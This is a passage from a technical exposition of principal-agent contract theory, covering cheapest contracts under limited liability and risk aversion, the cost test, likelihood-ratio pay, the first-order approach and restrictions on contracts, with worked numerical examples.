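The cost test asks whether a mixture reproduces the distribution of action $i$ exactly. Here the mixture only has to give each outcome a certain share of the probability that action $i$ gives it. Let $\phi$ be the largest share that a given mixture achieves for every outcome at once. Since payments are not negative, an agent who follows the mixture collects at least $\phi\, T_i$ under any contract. He will choose action $i$ only if $T_i - c_i$ is at least $\phi\, T_i$ minus the cost of the mixture, so when $\phi$ is below 1,

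$$T_i \;\geq\; \frac{c_i - \sum_{k \neq i} \gamma_k\, c_k}{1 - \phi} .$$

If an action passes the cost test, the lowest expected payment that induces it is the highest of these bounds, or zero if none is positive. A mixture makes the action expensive to induce if it saves the agent a lot of effort and still earns him most of the pay. In the running example, action 1 saves the agent 1 and gives the good outcome a probability of 0.1, a fifth of the 0.5 under action 2. The bound is therefore $1/(1 - 0.2) = 1.25$, as before.

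The share $\phi$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the mixture matches action $i$ exactly. If a mixture that matches exactly also costs the agent less than action $i$, no payment can induce action $i$. The left-hand side of every dual constraint then stays at zero as we scale up the multipliers, so the objective grows without limit.

Conversely, if the action passes the cost test, some contract induces it, and the dual objective cannot exceed the expected payment under that contract. So the dual is unbounded exactly when the action fails the test.

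A mixture of alternatives can raise the cost of inducing an action even when no single alternative would. In an example from *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts*, the last of five outcomes is worth 4 to the principal and the others are worth nothing.

| Action | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Outcome 5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 0 |
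| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

If action 1 were the only alternative to action 4, the principal could pay 4 for outcome 2, which action 1 never produces. Her expected payment would be 2/3, exactly the agent's cost. Similarly, paying 4 for outcome 3 would be enough if action 2 were the only alternative, and paying 4 for outcome 4 would be enough if action 3 were. But when all three are available, the agent can pick one at random, which gives every outcome at least half the probability that action 4 gives it. He then still receives at least half the expected payment and saves 2/3, so the expected payment must be at least $(2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3$. A payment of 8/3 for outcome 5 achieves this minimum. Action 4 then leaves the principal 2/3, whereas she gets 1 if she pays nothing and lets the agent take a free action.

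### Which outcomes to pay for

At the optimum, a payment can be positive only if the dual constraint for its outcome holds with equality. The principal therefore pays only for outcomes whose probability under the mixture with the highest bound is smallest relative to their probability under the intended action. A euro of expected pay on any other outcome would give the deviating agent more than $\phi$ euros in expectation.

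The principal also never needs to pay for more than $n - 1$ outcomes, where $n$ is the number of actions. If a linear program like this one has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. With $m$ outcomes, at least $m$ constraints hold with equality at a corner. At most $n - 1$ of those are incentive constraints. The rest set payments to zero, so at most $n - 1$ payments are positive. For example, with three actions and a thousand outcomes, two positive payments are enough.

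When the agent has only two actions, the principal can induce the costlier one by paying for a single outcome. She should choose the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the intended action divided by its probability under the alternative. If that is outcome $j$, the payment is

$$t_j = \frac{c_i - c_k}{p_{ij} - p_{kj}} .$$

In the sales case, an order is 3.5 times as likely if the salesperson telephones, and a month without an order is less likely. The company therefore pays only for orders, and the formula gives a payment of $100/0.5 = 200$ euros.

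The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome indicates the intended action, regardless of the outcome's value or frequency. Suppose an outcome occurs one time in a thousand under the intended action and never under the alternative, which costs the agent nothing. The principal could pay a thousand times the agent's cost for that outcome and nothing for any other. A risk-neutral agent would accept this contract, although he would almost always be paid nothing.

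The rule also covers a third action if it costs nothing and always leads to an outcome that is worthless to the principal and that the other actions never produce. She pays nothing for that outcome, so the action is equivalent to refusing the contract. Dütting and colleagues give such an example in their 2026 survey, using the same distributions as in their example in the previous section.

| Action | Outcome worth 0 | Outcome worth 1 | Outcome worth 7 | Cost |
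|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 |

To induce action 3, the principal has to make the agent prefer it to action 2. The outcome worth 7 is 5/3 times as likely under action 3 as under action 2, while the outcome worth 1 is only a third as likely. She therefore pays only for the outcome worth 7, and the formula gives a payment of $1/(5/6 - 1/2) = 3$. The contract $(0, 0, 3)$ costs her an expected 2.5. Expected revenue is 6, which leaves her 3.5. Inducing action 2 would cost her an expected 1 and leave her 3, so she does better by inducing action 3.

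If the principal also paid 1 for the outcome worth 1, the contract would be $(0, 1, 3)$. After his costs, the agent would then expect 1 from action 2 but only 2/3 from action 3. He would switch to action 2, and the principal's payoff would fall from 3.5 to 2.

### One program for every action

In Grossman and Hart's second step, the principal compares each action's expected revenue with the lowest expected payment that induces it. In the running example at $\mu = 3$, all her revenue comes from the good outcome, and the result of this comparison depends on whether that outcome is worth 5 or 10.

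| Action | Bonus | Expected payment | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff if the good outcome is worth 5 | Principal's payoff if it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | **1.25** | 3.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | **4.5** |

When the good outcome is worth 5, the principal should induce action 2, because action 3 would require a bonus of 5 and she would pay the agent all her revenue. She should switch to action 3 once the good outcome is worth more than 8.125, so action 3 is best for her when it is worth 10.

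The principal solves $n$ programs, one for each action, each with $m$ payments and $n - 1$ incentive constraints. She discards the actions whose programs are infeasible and compares the rest. At least one program always has a solution, because a contract that pays nothing induces any action that costs the agent nothing.

The whole procedure takes polynomial time, meaning the number of computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, traces this result for linear programming to Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. The number of arithmetic operations in that method can increase with the number of digits in the costs and probabilities. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the numbers of actions and outcomes.

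*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) left open whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists for optimal contracts. At the time, nobody knew whether one existed for linear programming in general, a question Stephen Smale had put on a list of major open problems in 1998. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one of several results described in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026). The algorithm also settles the question about contracts, because the principal can run it once for each action.

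### The agent's rent

In the running example, the agent's payoff of 0.25 from action 2 or 1.5 from action 3 is a rent, meaning expected pay beyond what covers his cost and the value of refusing. He receives it because he could earn something while doing less. With a bonus of 2.5, action 1 would give him an expected 0.25 for no effort, so action 2 must leave him at least that much after his cost.

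Rent makes greater effort more expensive for the principal than for the agent. Moving from action 2 to action 3 costs him 2 more but raises her expected payment by 3.25. The difference is 1.25 because she also pays the 2.5 increase in the bonus on good outcomes that action 2 would have produced anyway, which occur half the time.

Without limited liability, the principal would not have to leave him any rent. Subtracting the same amount from every payment does not affect the incentive constraints, so she can take any contract that induces action $i$ and lower its payments until the agent's payoff equals his outside option $\bar u$, the value of refusing. Participation prevents her from going any lower, so every implementable action costs her exactly

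$$C_i = c_i + \bar u .$$

For action 3 in the running example, with an outside option of zero, the principal can subtract 1.5 from both payments. The agent then receives 3.5 after the good outcome and pays her 1.5 after the bad one, so her expected payment equals his cost of 3. Selling him the project is similar and corresponds to the contract $t_j = r_j - W$, where $W$ is the largest expected surplus (revenue minus cost) that any action produces. But a sale induces only an action that maximises the surplus, while the subtraction works for any implementable action.

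The dual changes accordingly. When payments can be negative, its inequalities become equalities, and the participation constraint adds a multiplier of its own. Summing the equalities over all outcomes shows that this multiplier is 1, and the remaining conditions are

$$\sum_{k \neq i} \lambda_k\,(p_{ij} - p_{kj}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } j .$$

Only mixtures with exactly the same outcome distribution as action $i$ satisfy the dual's constraints. If none of these mixtures costs the agent less than action $i$, the dual's value is $c_i + \bar u$. If one does, the dual is unbounded. Partial imitation no longer raises the expected payment, because the principal can make the agent pay when an outcome suggests another action.

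The rent can also change which action the principal chooses. Suppose the good outcome is worth 8. Action 3 yields an expected surplus of $7.2 - 3 = 4.2$ and action 2 yields $4 - 1 = 3$. If payments could be negative, the principal would choose action 3 and keep all 4.2. Under limited liability, action 3 leaves her 2.7 and action 2 leaves her 2.75, so she chooses action 2. The agent's rent is then 0.25, and total surplus is 1.2 lower than under action 3.

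### When a better outcome earns the agent less

With more than two actions, the cheapest contract can look odd. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues give an example with four actions and six outcomes. The top row shows each outcome's value to the principal, and the last row the optimal contract, which induces action 3.

| | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
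| Action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 |
| Payment | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | |

The agent receives 3.93 when the outcome is worth 5, about half that when it is worth 5.1, and nothing when it is worth 5.2. Pay falls across these outcomes even though the distributions satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that better outcomes are stronger evidence of greater effort.

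The principal has to stop the agent from working too hard as well as too little. Action 4 raises expected revenue by 0.1 compared with action 3, but costs the agent 0.2 more. Without action 4, she could pay 8 for the outcome worth 5.1, which actions 1 and 2 never produce. Action 3 would then cost her an expected 2, with no rent. But action 4 produces that outcome more often, so under this contract the agent would prefer it to action 3. It would give the agent 0.8 after costs, compared with zero from action 3.

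She could instead pay only for the outcome worth 5, which actions 3 and 4 produce equally often. She would have to pay about 5.33 to cover the cost of action 3, but the agent would then get a higher payoff from action 2. The cheapest contract divides the pay between these two outcomes and adds a small payment for the outcome worth 4.9, which action 4 never produces. All four actions then give the agent the same payoff, about 0.04.

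The dual confirms that no contract for action 3 is cheaper. Multipliers of 9/11, 6/11 and 8/11 on actions 1, 2 and 4 give a lower bound of

$$\tfrac{9}{11}\,(2) + \tfrac{6}{11}\,(1) + \tfrac{8}{11}\,(-0.2) \approx 2.04 ,$$

which is the contract's expected payment. It leaves the principal 2.95. She cannot do better with another action, since even if she paid the agent only his cost, action 1 would leave her 2.01, action 2 would leave her 2.5 and action 4 would leave her 2.89.

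The contract uses three positive payments, the most that a problem with four actions ever requires. Dütting and colleagues report that action 3 costs more than 2.04 if the principal may pay for only two outcomes, or if a better outcome must never earn the agent less. The principal might still accept the higher cost, because under this contract an agent would gain 1.89 by making an outcome worth 5.1 look like one worth 5. A salesperson with a similar contract would have a reason to hide or cancel orders.

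## Finding the cheapest contract for a risk-averse agent

If the agent is risk-neutral and can make payments to the principal, she has to compensate him only for his effort and his outside option, because she can raise his bonus and lower his base pay to match without making him worse off. A risk-averse agent will accept pay that depends on orders only if it is higher on average than the salary he would take for the same work. That salary would give him no reason to telephone, so the principal has to pay him for the risk as well as the effort.

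Let $u(t)$ be the agent's utility from a payment $t$, with the cost of each action measured in the same units. His payoff from action $i$ is then $\sum_j p_{ij}\,u(t_j) - c_i$. The principal is still risk neutral.

### Choosing utilities instead of payments

When the incentive constraints contain $u(t_j)$, the first step of Grossman and Hart's method is no longer a linear program. It may not be convex either, because two contracts can both induce an action that the contract halfway between them does not.

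Grossman and Hart solved this problem by letting the principal choose the utility $v_j = u(t_j)$ that the agent receives after each outcome. Let $h$ be the inverse of $u$, so that $h(v)$ is the payment that gives him utility $v$. To find the cheapest contract for action $i$, she solves

$$\min_{v} \ \sum_j p_{ij}\, h(v_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j (p_{ij} - p_{kj})\, v_j \geq c_i - c_k \ \text{ for every } k \neq i, \qquad \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j - c_i \geq \bar u .$$

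The constraints are linear again, now in utilities instead of payments, and risk aversion appears only in the objective. Each extra unit of utility costs the principal more money than the last, so $h$ is convex. The expected payment is therefore convex too, which makes the first step a convex program. Sekiguchi adds that a strictly risk-averse agent has exactly one cheapest contract for each implementable action, whereas a risk-neutral agent may have many.

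### What the risk costs

In the running example at $\mu = 3$, with $u(t) = \ln t$, the agent's outside option is zero, which is the utility of receiving a payment of 1 without working. The incentive constraints for action 2 require the gap between the two utilities to be between 2.5 and 5. Participation requires the two utilities to average at least 1, the cost of the action.

Spreading the utilities further apart raises the expected payment, so the principal chooses the smallest gap and the lowest average. The utilities are 2.25 after the good outcome and −0.25 after the bad one, so the payments are $e^{2.25} \approx 9.49$ and $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$. Her expected payment is about 5.13. If she could observe the action, she would pay a fixed $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the risk costs her about 2.41. A gap of 3.75, halfway between the limits, would also induce action 2, but the expected payment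 would be 9.07.

| Action | Utility after good, bad outcome | Payment after good, bad outcome | Expected payment | Payment if the action were observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.25, −0.25 | 9.49, 0.78 | 5.13 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 3.5, −1.5 | 33.12, 0.22 | 29.83 | 20.09 |

The extra cost can change which action she wants. Suppose the good outcome is worth 50. If she could observe the action, action 3 would leave her 24.91 and action 2 would leave her 22.28. When she can't, action 3 leaves her only 15.17, and she settles for action 2, which leaves her 19.87. (Renegotiation can remove the risk premium if she learns what the agent did before the outcome arrives.)

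### What the assumptions are for

An earlier working-paper version by Grossman and Hart assumed, as above, that the agent's utility is separable in action and reward. In the published paper they assumed only that his preferences over income lotteries do not depend on his action. Krulce (1992), in *Efficiency wages and executive compensation*, a dissertation built on their model, writes the corresponding utility function in a form equivalent to

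$$g_i + s_i\, u(t), \qquad s_i > 0,$$

where $g_i$ and $s_i$ depend on the action. Setting every $s_i$ to 1 and $g_i$ to $-c_i$ gives the separable case. The more general form still makes every constraint linear in the utilities $v_j$, which is all the change of variable needs.

The agent must also rank the actions in the same order at every payment, so that "more costly action" has a clear meaning. His utility must be increasing and concave in pay, and must fall without limit as pay approaches its lowest permitted level. For every action, some fixed payment must give him the same utility as his outside option, so that the principal could hire him for that action if she could observe it.

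The remaining assumptions are that there are finitely many outcomes and that every action gives each of them a positive probability. These assumptions help ensure that a best contract exists. To see what can go wrong, suppose the running example also includes a disaster that happens once in a thousand times under action 1 and once in a million under action 2. The principal could pay a nearly fixed wage and cut the agent's utility by about 1,001 after a disaster. That would deter action 1 but lower his expected utility under action 2 by only 0.001. She would pay about 2.721, compared with 2.718 if she could see the action.

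If a single disastrous outcome is strong evidence of shirking, the principal can punish the agent when it occurs. With a continuous range of outcomes, there may always be a rarer outcome that is stronger evidence. Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2009), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, describe Mirrlees's example, in which the agent has logarithmic utility and the signals of his effort are normally distributed. The principal can keep lowering the signal threshold below which she punishes him and making the punishment harsher. Her payoff approaches what she would get if she could observe effort, but no contract attains it, so there is no best contract. This cannot happen when there are finitely many outcomes with probabilities bounded away from zero, because no outcome can then be arbitrarily strong evidence of shirking.

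### Whether the cost test still applies

If utility is separable and has no upper or lower limit, the cost test applies without change. Each $v_j$ can be any number, as each payment could before, the incentive constraints are the same inequalities, and the proof by Farkas's lemma does not use the objective. Sekiguchi therefore needs to assume only that the agent's utility is continuous, increasing and unbounded in both directions, not that the agent is risk averse. Logarithmic utility meets the condition, since $\ln t$ takes every real value over positive $t$.

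An upper limit on the agent's utility from money can stop the principal from inducing an action that passes the cost test. A lower limit alone does not, because the principal can add the same amount to every $v_j$ until all of them are above it. Suppose the agent's utility from money is $-e^{-t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Action 2 in the running example still needs a gap of 2.5 between the utilities from the good and bad outcomes. Even if the good outcome gives him almost zero, the bad one must give him −2.5 or less, so after his cost of 1 he can expect at most −2.25. If the principal could observe his action, a large salary for taking action 2 could bring him close to −1. An agent with an outside option of −2 would therefore accept such a salary, but no contract based on outcomes can both keep him and induce action 2, even though the action passes the cost test at $\mu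 = 3$.

If utility is bounded above and below, the incentive constraints alone can be impossible to satisfy. For example, if an agent's utility from money always lies between 0 and 2, no contract can induce an action that requires a utility gap of 2.5 between two payments.

The test can also pass an action that nobody could induce when utility is not separable. Suppose effort costs the agent money, so that he cares about pay minus cost and his utility is $-e^{-(t - c_i)}$. This equals $e^{c_i} \times (-e^{-t})$, which fits Grossman and Hart's assumption with $g_i = 0$ and $s_i = e^{c_i}$. Actions 1 and 2 give him

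$$-\big(0.1\,e^{-t_G} + 0.9\,e^{-t_B}\big) \quad \text{and} \quad -\big(1.36\,e^{-t_G} + 1.36\,e^{-t_B}\big),$$

where 1.36 is half of $e$. Both coefficients are larger for action 2, so he prefers action 1 under every contract. At $\mu = 3$ the cost test finds nothing wrong with action 2, because the coin toss between actions 1 and 3 costs more money. But the test adds costs up as if a euro of cost hurt equally at every level of pay. This agent feels the cost of effort most when he has worked and the outcome is bad, and a larger bonus for the good outcome does nothing about that.

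Krulce proves a lemma that Grossman and Hart had stated without proof. If utility has no upper limit, $s_i$ must be the same for every action. Otherwise, the agent would prefer the action with the larger $s_i$ at a high enough payment, even if he disliked it at lower payments, and the model does not allow his ranking of actions to change with the payment. Utility can therefore depart from the separable form only if it has an upper limit.

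### When the agent gets only his outside option

In the running example with logarithmic utility, the agent ends up with exactly his outside option. According to Krulce, Grossman and Hart prove that this always happens in three cases:

- The agent's utility is additively separable, or multiplicatively separable as in the example with $-e^{-(t - c_i)}$.
- There are only two outcomes.
- The principal wants the action the agent likes best.

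Under additive separability the principal can lower every $v_j$ by the same amount, just as she could lower a risk-neutral agent's payments. Under multiplicative separability all the utilities are negative, so she can achieve the same effect by multiplying them by a number slightly above 1.

Krulce shows that the agent also gets only his outside option when he has just two actions, or when the principal wants the action the agent likes least. If the agent has finitely many actions and gets more than his outside option, he must be indifferent between the intended action, one he likes better and one he likes less. The principal is then keeping him from working too hard as well as from shirking. Krulce also simulated random problems with utility functions that the proofs don't cover. For every combination of parameters, the agent got only his outside option more than 96% of the time.

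Krulce takes these results as evidence against one explanation of unemployment, in which firms pay above the market wage so that workers fear losing their jobs. But the model lets the principal push the agent's utility as low as she likes, which an employer cannot do if the worst sanction is dismissal. Hart and Holmstrom point out that limited wealth can leave a risk-averse agent with a rent too. For example, with square-root utility, which cannot fall below zero, the cheapest contract for action 2 pays 6.25 after the good outcome and nothing after the bad one, and the agent gets 0.25 more than his outside option of zero.

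### Which outcomes earn more

At the solution of the convex program, the payments satisfy

$$\frac{1}{u'(t_j)} \;=\; \nu + \sum_{k \neq i} \lambda_k \Big(1 - \frac{p_{kj}}{p_{ij}}\Big) \quad \text{for every outcome } j,$$

where $\nu$ is the multiplier on the participation constraint and each $\lambda_k$ is the multiplier on an incentive constraint. The left-hand side is the cost to the principal of giving the agent a little more utility after outcome $j$, and it rises with his pay. If no incentive constraint mattered, it would be the same for every outcome and he would get a salary. An alternative action with a positive multiplier lowers his pay after outcomes that are more likely under that alternative and raises it after the others.

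For logarithmic utility, the left-hand side is $t_j$. In the running example, $\nu$ is about 5.13, $\lambda_1$ is about 5.44 and $\lambda_3$ is zero. The good outcome is a fifth as likely under action 1 as under action 2, so its $t_j$ is $5.13 + 0.8 \times 5.44 \approx 9.49$. The bad outcome is 1.8 times as likely under action 1, so its $t_j$ is $5.13 - 0.8 \times 5.44 \approx 0.78$.

The cheapest contract for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability pays only for the outcomes with the best likelihood ratios. A risk-averse agent's pay varies with the ratio across all outcomes, because concentrating it on a few would expose him to more risk. Hart and Holmstrom observe that the payments follow the logic of statistical inference, as if the principal were using the outcome to infer what the agent did, even though she already knows because she designed the contract to make him do it.

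Because pay depends on what an outcome reveals and not on what it is worth, the contract has few general properties. *G5212*, Dean's (2017) lecture slides on game theory, summarises what Grossman and Hart prove about the contract the principal finally chooses. The agent's pay cannot fall with every improvement in the outcome, and neither can the amount the principal keeps. With two actions and two outcomes, this means that the agent gets a base wage plus some share of the extra revenue from the better outcome, up to all of it.

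These results apply only after the second step. In the running example, the cheapest contract for action 2 has a bonus of 8.71, which would exceed the extra revenue if the good outcome were worth only 5. But the principal would not want action 2 in that case, because she prefers it to action 1 only when the good outcome is worth more than 10.33.

Beyond that, the optimal contract can have nearly any shape. Hart and Holmstrom show this by starting with a two-action problem in which optimal pay rises with output. They relabel each output level as a linear function of the pay it earns. This leaves the likelihood ratios unchanged, so the payments stay the same, but the optimal contract is now linear in output. Relabelling output in other ways produces other shapes.

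To guarantee that better outcomes earn the agent more, economists usually assume the monotone likelihood ratio property and convexity of the distribution function. The second condition concerns an action whose cost is a weighted average of the costs of two others. For every outcome, this action must be no more likely to produce that outcome or a worse one than a random choice between the other two, with the weights as probabilities.

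In a two-stage proof, Dean deletes every action that costs more than the intended one and finds the cheapest contract for the actions that remain. Only cheaper actions can then have positive multipliers, and under the monotone likelihood ratio property each of them makes pay rise with the outcome.

Now suppose that when the deleted actions are restored, the agent prefers one of them, $k$, to the intended action. He must be indifferent between the intended action and some less costly action $l$, because otherwise the principal could have paid a fixed salary. The cost of the intended action is a weighted average of the costs of $k$ and $l$, so by convexity its outcomes are at least as good as those of the corresponding mixture of $k$ and $l$. Since the agent earns more for better outcomes, his payoff from the intended action is at least the weighted average of his payoffs from $k$ and $l$.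 But $l$ gives him the same payoff as the intended action and $k$ gives him more, so the average must exceed his payoff from the intended action, which is a contradiction.

In the running example with two outcomes, the convexity assumption holds exactly when $\mu$ is at least 2, which is also when action 2 passes the cost test.

### Better information and greater risk aversion

If the agent is risk-neutral and can make payments, noise in the outcome doesn't change the principal's cost of inducing an action, as long as the action remains implementable. If the agent is risk-averse, better information can lower that cost. Suppose that in the running example the principal sees only a report of the outcome, which is wrong one time in ten. The probability of a good report is 0.18 under action 1, 0.5 under action 2 and 0.82 under action 3. To induce action 2, the gap in the agent's utility between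 good and bad results must rise from 2.5 to 3.125, which raises the expected payment from 5.13 to 6.77.

This is an instance of a general result that Hart and Holmstrom credit to Grossman and Hart and to Gjesdal. If one signal is another with noise added, the principal never does worse with the clean signal. Any contract based on the noisy signal gives the agent some average utility for each value of the clean one. If the principal saw the clean signal, she could give him that average directly. He would have the same incentives and bear less risk, so she would pay no more.

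An additional signal is worth including in the contract when it changes the likelihood ratios. Hart and Holmstrom show that, in the two-action case, it is worthless otherwise. A firm might therefore compare a salesperson's orders with those of colleagues in similar districts. The colleagues' orders alone provide no information about the salesperson's effort, but they help to show whether the market caused a poor month.

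For small risks, the premium the principal pays is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, h''(\bar v)\, \mathrm{Var}(v), \qquad \text{where} \quad h''(\bar v) = \frac{-u''(t)/u'(t)}{u'(t)^2} ,$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average utility the contract delivers and $t = h(\bar v)$. The variance of the utilities depends on how well the outcomes distinguish the actions, and the numerator of $h''$ is the standard measure of risk aversion. In the running example, the formula gives a premium of 2.12, while the true premium is 2.41. If the agent's marginal utility at $t$ stays the same, doubling his risk aversion there roughly doubles the premium. Krulce notes that an infinitely risk-averse employee prefers a fixed wage to any other pay, and the employer cannot offer him an incentive.

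The premium for action 2 also depends on the agent's outside option. With logarithmic utility, raising the outside option by 1 multiplies every payment by $e$, so the premium rises from 2.41 to 6.56. A richer agent needs a larger difference in pay to get the same difference in utility.

### The first-order approach

For effort $a$ on a continuous scale, the first-order approach keeps a single incentive condition: the agent's expected utility must have zero slope at the intended effort. If $f(x \mid a)$ is the probability density of outcome $x$ and $f_a$ its rate of change with effort, the condition for optimal pay becomes

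$$\frac{1}{u'(t(x))} = \nu + \lambda\, \frac{f_a(x \mid a)}{f(x \mid a)} .$$

The formula now has a single incentive multiplier, and it replaces the likelihood ratios with the proportional rate at which each outcome's probability changes with effort. It also works with infinitely many outcomes, whereas Grossman and Hart's method requires a finite number.

Ke and Ryan (2017), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, give a simple example of how this condition can mislead, as Mirrlees warned. The principal picks a number $z$ and the agent picks $a$ between −2 and 2. His payoff is $-za - (a^2 - 1)^2$ and hers is $za - 2a^2$. The first-order approach gives $z = 3/2$ and $a = 1/2$, or the same values with both signs reversed, and she would get 0.25 in either case. But when $z = 3/2$, $a = 1/2$ is a local minimum of the agent's payoff. He would get about −1.31 there and 1.5 from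 $a = -1$, and his best choice is close to −1.15, which leaves the principal with about −4.4. Her optimum is $z = 0$, where the agent's best choices are 1 and −1 and she gets −2.

Mirrlees proposed putting some of the missing constraints back. These "no-jump" constraints stop the agent from switching to a distant effort level where the slope is also zero. It is hard to know which ones to include, because that depends on the contract the principal is trying to find. As part of the optimisation, Ke and Ryan search for the no-jump constraint that is hardest to satisfy. They show that a single one is enough under the monotone likelihood ratio property and some technical conditions.

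Mirrlees proposed, and Rogerson verified in 1985, that the shortcut is valid under the two assumptions used above for increasing pay. If pay rises with the outcome and the distribution function is convex in effort, the agent's expected utility is concave in effort, so it has no second peak he could move to.

Hart and Holmstrom call these conditions very restrictive and "economically rather peculiar". They know of no family of distributions that satisfies both in the most natural case, where output equals effort plus random noise. The easiest way to construct a family that satisfies both is to let effort set the weights on two fixed distributions, which Grossman and Hart called the spanning condition. The agent's expected pay is then linear in effort, and the first-order approach works under any contract.

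Azevedo and Wolff (2025) explain in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* that Jewitt's 1988 conditions allow more distributions but require the payment schedule to be concave in output. This requirement excludes stock options, which pay nothing until the share price passes a threshold.

### How widely the approach is valid

Azevedo and Wolff argue that the earlier conditions are so strict because they have to work for every outside option, including very poor ones. They use Grossman and Hart's first step, fixing the intended effort and writing the contract in utilities, and require payments to be non-negative. They prove that the first-order approach finds the cheapest contract for any given positive effort, provided the agent's outside option is good enough. They assume the monotone likelihood ratio property and some regularity conditions on utility, cost and the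 lower tail of the output distribution, but do not need a convex distribution function or a concave payment schedule.

In their main example, output is normally distributed around the agent's effort with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent has logarithmic utility and initial wealth of $50,000. The first-order approach is valid at every positive reservation wage they plot, up to $50,000, but fails at −$1,000. They find the same pattern with Poisson-distributed output and with utility that has constant absolute risk aversion.

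When the agent's outside option is poor, the principal can offer a contract that pays nothing unless output is fairly high. The agent may then be as well off making almost no effort as making the intended effort, and a condition on the slope of his expected utility at the intended effort does not rule this out. If his outside option is better, she must also pay him at lower levels of output, and his expected utility becomes concave in effort.

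The case in which the approach fails, a negative reservation wage, is less odd than it sounds. An agent who makes no effort and receives no payment still has his initial wealth, so any reservation wage below zero makes the participation constraint redundant. Models with limited liability and a worthless outside option, like those in the previous section, are on the borderline, with a reservation wage of zero. The theorem also does not specify in general how good the outside option has to be. The evidence that any positive reservation wage is enough comes from the examples.

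In practice, the principal can check whether the first-order approach has found the cheapest contract for a given effort. The approach drops constraints, so its contract costs no more than the true cheapest one. She can calculate the agent's payoff from every other effort level under that contract. If none is higher than the payoff from the intended effort, the contract satisfies all the constraints and is therefore the cheapest. If one is higher, she has found a no-jump constraint to add. Azevedo and Wolff supply an algorithm that handles both cases with very little computation.

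## How limits on payments and other contract rules change the test

The cost test assumes that the principal can attach any payment to any outcome, but real contracts are usually more restricted. A company may have a fixed budget for bonuses, or it may refuse to pay less for a better result. Such rules leave the principal with fewer ways to deter the agent from choosing other actions, so she may be unable to induce an action that passes the cost test.

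As we saw, a ban on negative payments does not change which actions are implementable. Other rules do, and the same calculation gives the right test for each.

### One calculation for every rule

Take a mixture $\gamma$ of the other actions. Let $p_{\gamma j}$ be the probability it gives outcome $j$, $c_\gamma$ its expected cost and $T_\gamma$ its expected pay. A contract deters the mixture if

$$T_i - T_\gamma \;\geq\; c_i - c_\gamma .$$

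The right-hand side is what the mixture saves the agent, and the left-hand side depends on the contract. Let $A(\gamma)$ be the left-hand side's largest value under any permitted contract, or infinity if it has no upper limit. If the saving is greater than $A(\gamma)$, no permitted contract deters the mixture, so none induces action $i$.

Now suppose that the saving is at most $A(\gamma)$ for every mixture. Then some permitted contract deters each mixture, but it might be a different contract each time, and the principal needs one that deters them all. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, shows that she can find one. Imagine that the principal picks a permitted contract $t$, an opponent picks a mixture, and she wins

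$$D(t, \gamma) \;=\; \sum_j (p_{ij} - p_{\gamma j})\, t_j \;-\; (c_i - c_\gamma) .$$

This amount is linear in the payments and in the weights of the mixture. Suppose also that the permitted payments are bounded, and that any average of two permitted contracts is itself permitted. According to the theorem, the principal then does as well by moving first as by waiting to see the mixture:

$$\max_t \min_\gamma D(t, \gamma) \;=\; \min_\gamma \max_t D(t, \gamma) .$$

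If she can deter each mixture with its own contract, the right-hand side is at least zero, and so is the left-hand side. One contract therefore deters every mixture, including each single action. When payments have no upper limit, Farkas's lemma gives the same conclusion for any rule made up of finitely many linear inequalities.

So action $i$ is implementable under a rule exactly when $c_i - c_\gamma \leq A(\gamma)$ for every mixture, and we only need to work out $A(\gamma)$. Without any rule, the principal can make the difference in pay as large as she likes unless the mixture has the same outcome distribution as action $i$. In that case the difference is always zero, which gives the ordinary cost test. The table gives the test under the other rules.

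| Permitted contracts | What rules the action out | When to use this version |
|---|---|---|
| Any payments, or any non-negative payments | A cheaper mixture with the same outcome distribution | The principal can pay large sums for any outcome |
| Pay never falls as the outcome improves | A cheaper mixture with the same or a stochastically better distribution | The agent could hide or spoil good results |
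| Payments between 0 and $M$ | A mixture that saves more than $M$ times its distance from the intended distribution | A budget or a law limits the largest payment |
| A fixed share of revenue | A cheaper mixture with a larger expected surplus | The principal knows only average revenues, or wants a simple commission |
| Several contracts, with the choice among them left open | A cheaper single action with the same distribution | The agent judges each action by its worst case and does not randomise |

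### Contracts that never pay less for a better outcome

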